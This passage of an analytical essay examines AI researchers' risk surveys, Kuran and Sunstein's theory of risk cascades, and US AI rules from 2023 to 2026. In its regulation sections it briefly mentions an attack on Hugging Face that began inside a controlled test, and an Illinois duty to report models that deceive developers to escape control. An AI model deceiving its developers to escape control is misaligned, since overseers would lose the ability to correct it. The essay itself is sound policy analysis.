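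Researchers, like voters, worried more about more immediate dangers. More than 80 percent found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could make false information easier to spread, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk.

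### Who answers, and how the question affects them

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If worried people were more willing to answer, the results exaggerate the field's concern. If researchers who would give at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were three times as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be about 26 percent instead of the reported 51, so even a strong bias would leave a large minority with serious worries. If they were half as likely to respond, their true share would be about 68 percent.

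A threefold difference seems large for a survey that AI Impacts presented as about progress in AI, not danger. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

Self-selection is much stronger when the subject is openly risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection can also affect surveys that choose their experts by qualification. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted work at a safety or governance organization as a qualification, and only 20 percent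 of the 826 experts whose response could be tracked completed the survey.

The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that AI Impacts promotes the idea of an existential threat by asking about it. Someone who has never considered the question may write 5 percent because zero seems overconfident. The survey's own results support some of this doubt, because the answers depended heavily on wording. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, and the typical answer was 2042. When it asked about every occupation instead, the typical answer was 2098. Respondents whose typical answer shifts by 56 years with the wording don't have precise forecasts in mind. Comparing results from different years is safer than relying on any single number, because the same wording probably distorts each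 survey in a similar way.

### Forecasters and company staff

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-term questions, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical AI expert said 3 percent and the typical superforecaster 0.38 percent. The participants then argued for months, but their estimates hardly converged. If they had readily followed others, their estimates should have moved closer together, so the result suggests that well-informed people are hard to draw into an informational cascade, at least when they have to give reasons.

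The 3 percent forecast is lower than AI Impacts' 5 percent from the same year, but it covered only extinction, and only by a set date. Neither group changed its forecast because of public alarm, which had not yet begun.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026, it asked them how likely an AI catastrophe was that would kill at least a tenth of all people. Bloomberg summarized the results as showing that humanity would probably not be wiped out but that the odds were still disturbingly high. The panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face, so its answers can serve as a baseline if the institute repeats the question. In earlier rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts, and the typical expert expected far less than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

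AI Impacts probably reached few people at those companies, because the companies have published less and less at the conferences where it finds its respondents. Its surveys therefore measure the opinion of academics and ordinary industry researchers better than that of the people who spoke out in 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. This was a stronger claim than that of the typical researcher in the survey, who gave 10 percent to a broader set of outcomes with no deadline.

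The evidence of what company staff privately think is mostly testimony. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he has heard the same people "express fear privately." If he is right, executives were falsifying their beliefs to seem calm. But he had just resigned in protest, named nobody, and would tend to remember conversations that supported his view.

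### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People often hide a belief because they underestimate how many others share it. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported several major climate policies, while the average American guessed that only 37 to 43 percent did.

Dan Hendrycks claims that AI researchers made the same mistake about their colleagues in 2023. AI Impacts could have tested this by asking its respondents to guess what share of the others would give at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, then comparing the guesses with the true share. Neither its four surveys nor the public polls above included such a question.

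The closest substitute is the Politico poll's question about whether researchers who warn of AI's dangers are sincere. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that the public considers the warnings genuine. This trust leaves people vulnerable to feigned alarm, but they are right to be concerned if the researchers are sincere and well informed.

### Which readings fit the researchers

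Of the two AI Impacts surveys closest to the 2023 surge in concern, one ended months before the release of ChatGPT and the other took place about five months after the statement on extinction. The typical estimate of the danger was 5 percent in both, so the letters did not persuade the average researcher or reflect a new fear among researchers.

Steady concern in anonymous surveys could also mean that researchers were feigning alarm in public, but this is unlikely. In October 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That is hundreds of people in one survey, while only a little over 100 professors of AI had signed the statement on extinction. Far more researchers held the concern privately than voiced it under their own names, as the hidden-belief reading predicts.

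"Hidden" is too strong a word for some of this concern, however. AI Impacts had published the same typical estimate after its first survey, and its *FAQ* says that paper was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, so researchers could have known that many colleagues saw some danger. The surveys also did not ask whether anyone had been afraid to speak. A researcher who put the chance at 5 percent may have kept quiet because he did not think it was worth mentioning.

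The view that researchers were responding to evidence fits the change in their timelines, which shortened sharply after they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also gets some support from what happened between 2023 and 2024, when researchers' typical estimate of the danger rose while concern about extinction among the American public fell by seven points. Researchers were evidently not following the public mood, although they could still have been following one another.

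In the December 2024 answers, about half of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, some 21 months before Coxon resigned. Portfolio concluded that the wave of news about AI's dangers was based on years of measurable uncertainty among experts and was not just media panic. This is correct about where the concern came from, but answers from 2024 cannot show whether the events of 2026 increased it.

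Surveys after the summer are too small or too different to show whether researchers' concern has grown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October, and almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 percent preferred a slower pace, so there may have been little change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping. This may well be the Cybernews survey with those two answers added together, since both reports deal with self-improving AI. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

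An average also leaves out people who decline to give an estimate. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, that others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and that a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

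If AI Impacts asks its question again and the median is still about 10 percent, the hidden-belief reading will seem as plausible for researchers in 2026 as it does for those in 2023. A much higher median would mean that researchers had changed their minds during or before the surge, because of the incidents or because of one another. A new survey of staff at the leading companies would have no baseline, because nobody has published an anonymous survey of what they believed before they began to speak out.

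## Safeguards and rule-making when public alarm is high

Governments usually have to respond to public alarm before anyone knows what caused it. Surveys that could show whether people were worried all along take years, while voters may demand a law within weeks. Kuran and Sunstein took up this problem in the last part of their 1999 article. They accepted that a rush to act does no harm when the danger is serious and the measures work. But they thought cascades were a major source, perhaps the leading one, of the scares that had distorted American regulation.

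### The reforms of 1999

Kuran and Sunstein began with evidence that the government protected people inconsistently. According to one estimate they cite, the government could have saved 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. In a footnote, they cited the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, who disputed such figures, partly because the calculations give less weight to lives saved in the future. This makes cancer rules look especially expensive, since cancer takes decades to develop.

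Each of their proposals acts at a particular point between the first alarm and the finished law.

| Reform | What it is meant to interrupt | How |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for knowing falsehoods about products | Someone starts a scare with a lie | Producers who lose money can sue |
| Public website on risks | People judge a danger by what others say about it | Anyone can look up the scientific estimates |
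| Peer review | An agency relies on a weak study | Outside scientists check the study |
| Risk committee in Congress | Legislators respond to each scare in isolation | One committee ranks dangers and influences budgets |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Public demand turns directly into a rule | Officials estimate the rule's benefits and harms |
| Stronger White House review | Small risks use up resources that large ones need | One office sets priorities and corrects popular errors |
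| Review by the courts | A harmful rule takes effect | Judges strike down rules that do more harm than good |

The penalties were the most controversial proposal because they restrict speech. Twelve states already had laws that let producers of perishable food claim damages from people who knowingly spread falsehoods about it. Texas beef producers sued the television host Oprah Winfrey under such a law and lost, apparently because they could not show that she had said anything she knew to be false. People normally answer false speech with more speech, but Kuran and Sunstein argued that this may fail during a cascade, when defending the product damages a person's reputation. They admitted that fear of lawsuits could also silence people who know of real dangers. They also thought that most of the campaigners in their article more or less believed their own warnings, so the laws would have applied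 to few of them.

The website was the only proposal aimed directly at people who hide their views. It would have published Kuran and Sunstein's paired surveys, one anonymous and one not, so that silent skeptics could see how many others privately agreed with them. A high school student could have understood its simplest pages, and it would have presented both sides where scientists disagreed. Kuran and Sunstein wanted a private organization like Consumer Reports to run it because they thought a government site would have more trouble staying out of partisan politics.

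Kuran and Sunstein wanted the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal agencies' rules, to make sure neglected dangers received attention as well as to restrain excessive rules. Sunstein later ran the office from 2009 to 2012. Since 2004 the White House has also required agencies to have influential scientific findings peer reviewed before publishing them. Congress has never created the proposed risk committee, whose hearings were supposed to let it "strike when the iron is cold."

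### What they would have changed

Kuran and Sunstein thought Flight 800 was the easiest of their cases to reconsider. They wrote that most of the security proposals would have failed a cost-benefit analysis because they would have led more people to drive. They cited an earlier proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats, which was defeated partly because an analysis found that it would increase deaths by putting more families on the road.

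But cost-benefit analysis also delayed the right response to Flight 800. In 1998 and 2001, industry advisers told the Federal Aviation Administration that filling fuel tanks with inert gas would cost more than it was worth. Engineers at the agency then developed a simpler system, and the agency issued the rule in 2008, 12 years after the explosion.

Kuran and Sunstein claimed that peer review and cost-benefit analysis would have exposed the NRDC's estimate for Alar as vastly exaggerated. They conceded that growers might have had to give up the chemical anyway before the results came out. They also thought that officials could have reassured people more forcefully. But the EPA had a much lower estimate at the time, and parents were still frightened. A website with sound figures might have had the same limited effect as the balanced articles in Jagiello and Hills's experiment, which improved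 people's accuracy more than their mood.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that a risk committee might have kept Superfund smaller after Love Canal by showing that spending billions of dollars on old waste dumps was indefensible. This is plausible because the committee would have had to influence Congress, not calm the residents. Peer review is a less convincing remedy because the governor's panel reviewed the reports of serious harm, and its review had little effect. Reviewers in 1980 also could not have known about the excess of premature births that state researchers reported three decades later. If they had convinced everyone that the site was harmless, they would have ended some justified worry too.

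### Whether fear is a mistake or a value

Six years later Sunstein made a broader case for expert regulation in his book *Laws of Fear*. Its critics questioned whether experts should overrule public fear at all. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argued that he had overlooked cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society. People who value equality and distrust commerce tend to see industry as dangerous, while people who prize individual freedom tend to see guns as safe. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) added that supporters of strict gun laws care less about safety than about what guns stand for. Scientists may know better than the public how many people a hazard will kill, but he argued that this gives them no special authority to decide which vision of society the law should express.

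Kahan also argued that experts disagree with one another along the same cultural lines, so insulating them from the public would not remove values from their decisions. An experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017 suggests why expertise may not help. Participants interpreted a small table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half read it correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped liberals mainly when the right answer was that gun control had worked, and conservatives mainly when it had not. People were using their skill to defend what they already thought. A website of accurate statistics could therefore widen a disagreement about risk.

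Careless thinking cannot easily explain why opinions on unrelated dangers are correlated. Americans who deny that people are warming the planet are also likely to consider nuclear power safe and to oppose gun control. If they were simply worse at judging evidence, they should disagree with scientists on many subjects, but on nuclear power they are closer to the scientists than people who accept human-caused warming are.

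Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a result of bounded rationality, the limits on people's knowledge and ability to reason. He thought members of a group fear the same things largely because they influence one another and because their moral commitments distort their judgment of facts. In the terms of Kuran and Sunstein (1999), the group may have had its own local cascade, in which case the people who spoke first could matter as much as the group's values. Sunstein concluded that democracies should respond to people's values, not their factual errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy does not allow officials simply to dismiss popular fears as such errors.

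The two sides had more in common than this exchange suggests. In *Experts, Economists, Democrats* (1997), Sunstein had already criticized expert rankings of risk for ignoring citizens' judgments that were "far from irrational." In 1999 he and Kuran wrote that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, voters might legitimately want the power plants regulated first. Kahan thought some public attitudes to risk were too unjust for a liberal state to act on. He suggested that the best defense of cost-benefit analysis might be that its dry language keeps the law from endorsing one group's way of life. He also admitted that his belief that values shape fears, rather than the reverse, rested mainly on theory, although a colleague's analysis of survey data supported it.

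They disagreed mostly about how to treat a fear that mixes values with factual claims, as most fears do. One test is whether the fear would persist if the facts turned out to be reassuring. Suppose a mother learns that the risk from Alar is one in 250,000. If she relaxes, her fear was based on a factual mistake. If she still objects to growers exposing children to any risk for a better-looking harvest, she is expressing a value that no estimate of cancers can refute. Whether an AI system could escape its developers' control is a factual question, but whether a few companies may take even a small chance with everyone's lives without asking them is a question of values, which AI researchers have no more authority to settle than anyone else.

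### Catastrophes that have never happened

Cost-benefit analysis works best for frequent accidents. Officials considering a rule on car brakes have thousands of crashes to study, but there are no recorded disasters caused by an AI system beyond human control.

Suppose a rule on AI would cost $1 billion a year and make a disaster that kills ten million people less likely. If each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, the disaster would cost $100 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one in 100,000 each year. Its benefits would be ten times its cost if it lowered the chance by one in 10,000, but a tenth of its cost if it lowered the chance by one in a million. Nobody could tell these cases apart by observation, so the result depends on whose guess the analysts use.

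Waiting for better evidence may not help. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were as high as 10 percent a year, there would be a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Ten quiet years would therefore be only modest evidence of safety, and mostly about older, weaker systems. If the first disaster were irreversible, proof of the danger would come too late to prevent it.

The same arithmetic can also justify almost any rule, because a large enough imaginary disaster makes even a tiny reduction in risk look worthwhile. Rules also create risks. Slowing AI might delay a useful medicine, for example, and Kuran and Sunstein wanted agencies to weigh the deaths a rule causes against those it prevents. Sunstein's main complaint about the precautionary principle, which says governments should guard against dangers before they have proof, was that every option carries risks. However,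 in *Laws of Fear* he made a narrow exception, called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for the worst dangers.

The lack of past disasters to count also weakens cost-benefit analysis as a check on cascades, because analysts have to rely on expert opinion, such as the typical estimate of 10 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. If the researchers in that survey formed their views by listening to one another, the most important number in the analysis would itself come from a cascade. Shielding analysts from public pressure would not prevent that. Rules that produce information, such as requirements to report accidents or let outsiders test a system, are easier to defend because they are worth having whether the danger is large or small.

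### The executive order of 2023

Kuran and Sunstein's theory suggests that a surge of public concern produces hasty, expensive rules that outlast the evidence for them. AI rules adopted near the surges of 2023 and 2026 offer some evidence on this, but a few prominent measures are not a representative sample.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, seven months after the pause letter. Much of it built on older work. The White House had published principles for the use of AI in October 2022, and in January 2023 a federal agency had issued guidance on managing AI's risks, which Congress had ordered in 2020. The main new requirement was that companies report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The order also told agencies to study whether AI could help people make biological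 weapons. These provisions were closer to the fears of spring 2023 than the 2022 principles, which dealt mostly with discrimination and privacy. The letters may have caused the shift, but so may GPT-4, which came out in the same weeks.

A film may have contributed too. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that summer and found plenty more to worry about. This is a small example of the availability heuristic, though Reed also said scientists had briefed Biden.

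President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. The party in power had changed, but no one had shown that the danger was smaller than Biden thought, and Pew's surveys show that the public was still concerned. Kuran and Sunstein expected policies produced by a cascade to persist because critics are afraid to speak, but Republicans had openly promised to repeal this one. An executive order is also much easier to undo than a law like Superfund.

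### Laws written between the surges

The order is no longer in effect, but its threshold is still used in state law. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois act's definitions as nearly identical to those in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025.

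The California law goes back to the 2023 surge. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a bill on powerful AI models in September 2023. The legislature passed a stricter version the next year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. After their report, Wiener's narrower SB 53 became law in 2025, when there was less alarm about AI than in either 2023 or 2026. This is close to the sequence Kuran and Sunstein wanted, in which an alarm puts a problem on the agenda, outside experts review it, and legislators act after the alarm has subsided.

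State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in the same legislature in early 2025, more than a year before the resignations and incidents of 2026. In its early form, the bill would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers, who would have gained some protection in lawsuits in return. The idea resembles Kuran and Sunstein's private risk information center, and also assumes that a private body will judge fairly to protect its reputation. That assumption is weaker when the companies under review choose and pay the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by banks gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed.

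Illinois legislators also wrote their bill before the main events of 2026. The state House approved it unanimously on May 27 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 15 days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and two months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The companies preferred a federal law, but an OpenAI representative told a state Senate committee in April that OpenAI was open to a coordinated approach by the states.

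Earlier incidents helped to sell the bill. Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the House, said that the dangers were not theoretical, as reported in WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He acted as an availability entrepreneur by citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model. But the bill's text came largely from laws that predated at least the Mythos announcement. The main addition was a requirement for annual independent audits, whereas New York requires only one. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

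Kuran and Sunstein proposed peer review of the government's evidence that a danger existed. Auditors in Illinois will instead check whether companies follow their own published safety plans (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak plan could pass.

Illinois's frontier AI law also reverses the idea behind food disparagement laws. From January 2027, it prohibits developers from making material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Kuran and Sunstein worried mostly about false alarms, but an AI company would usually have more reason to give false reassurance.

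Most other duties begin only in January 2028. Companies will then have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the deception must occur "outside a controlled test" and that attack began inside one. Legislators who had waited until August might have written this provision differently. Legislators who act before an alarm have time to think, but they cannot learn from the events that cause it.

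Congress could still undo the state laws. The draft federal law that Anthropic promoted in October 2026 would override many of them.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026, looks much more like a response to a surge of concern. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month. Seventeen days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

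The surge probably explains why the signing happened that month and why the rivals signed together. It explains less about what they signed, because Illinois had already made outside audits compulsory. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that proposals often exist for years before a crisis gives their supporters a chance to pass them. The EPA's draft of Superfund was one such proposal, and outside audits of AI companies seem to have been another.

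Signing also carried little risk for the companies, since the promise was unenforceable and could help protect their reputations. The accord is therefore weak evidence that any signatory had become more worried. It needs no repeal, since a company that loses interest can stop complying.

These measures consist mainly of duties to test, publish and report, which is partly why the companies could support them. None resembles the costly overreaction that Kuran and Sunstein feared. Critics who want limits on how powerful AI systems can become would call this a failure to act. When an alarm ends in mild rules, the alarm may have been exaggerated or the industry may have been strong enough to weaken the response, and it is impossible to tell which from the rules alone.

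### Who provides the information now

Parts of the public risk website that Kuran and Sunstein imagined now exist for AI. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each with contributions from about 100 experts. The report describes what researchers know about the risks of AI and where they disagree, but makes no policy recommendations.

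The report does not rank AI against other dangers, which was the main purpose of the proposed website. It is also long and, apart from some shorter updates, appears about once a year, whereas Coxon's post reached most of its audience within a day. Bengio, who oversees the report, signed both open letters in 2023, so people who think those letters were part of a panic may not trust it. Kuran and Sunstein warned that people who mistrust the reviewers will look elsewhere for information and be easier to mislead.

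Britain and the United States also announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Their staff test new models, sometimes before release, and the British institute publishes many of its findings. This resembles the independent fact-finding that Kuran and Sunstein wanted from OIRA when experts doubted a popular claim. But OIRA could in principle influence every federal agency, while the institutes have no such authority and depend largely on companies to give them access. Neither institute compares the costs and benefits of proposed rules. OIRA reviews the rules of federal agencies, not state laws or voluntary accords.

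In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflected changes in political priorities, which supports Kuran and Sunstein's preference for a private organization. The American institute, a product of the 2023 surge, nevertheless outlasted Biden's order.

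No organization compares what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names, which would be the most direct way to detect hidden beliefs. The closest legal provision is in the Illinois law, which from 2028 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and forbids retaliation against them. This could help an engineer who would lose her job or her shares by speaking in public. But her report would go to her employer, so neither the public nor her colleagues would learn how many people in the company shared her concern.
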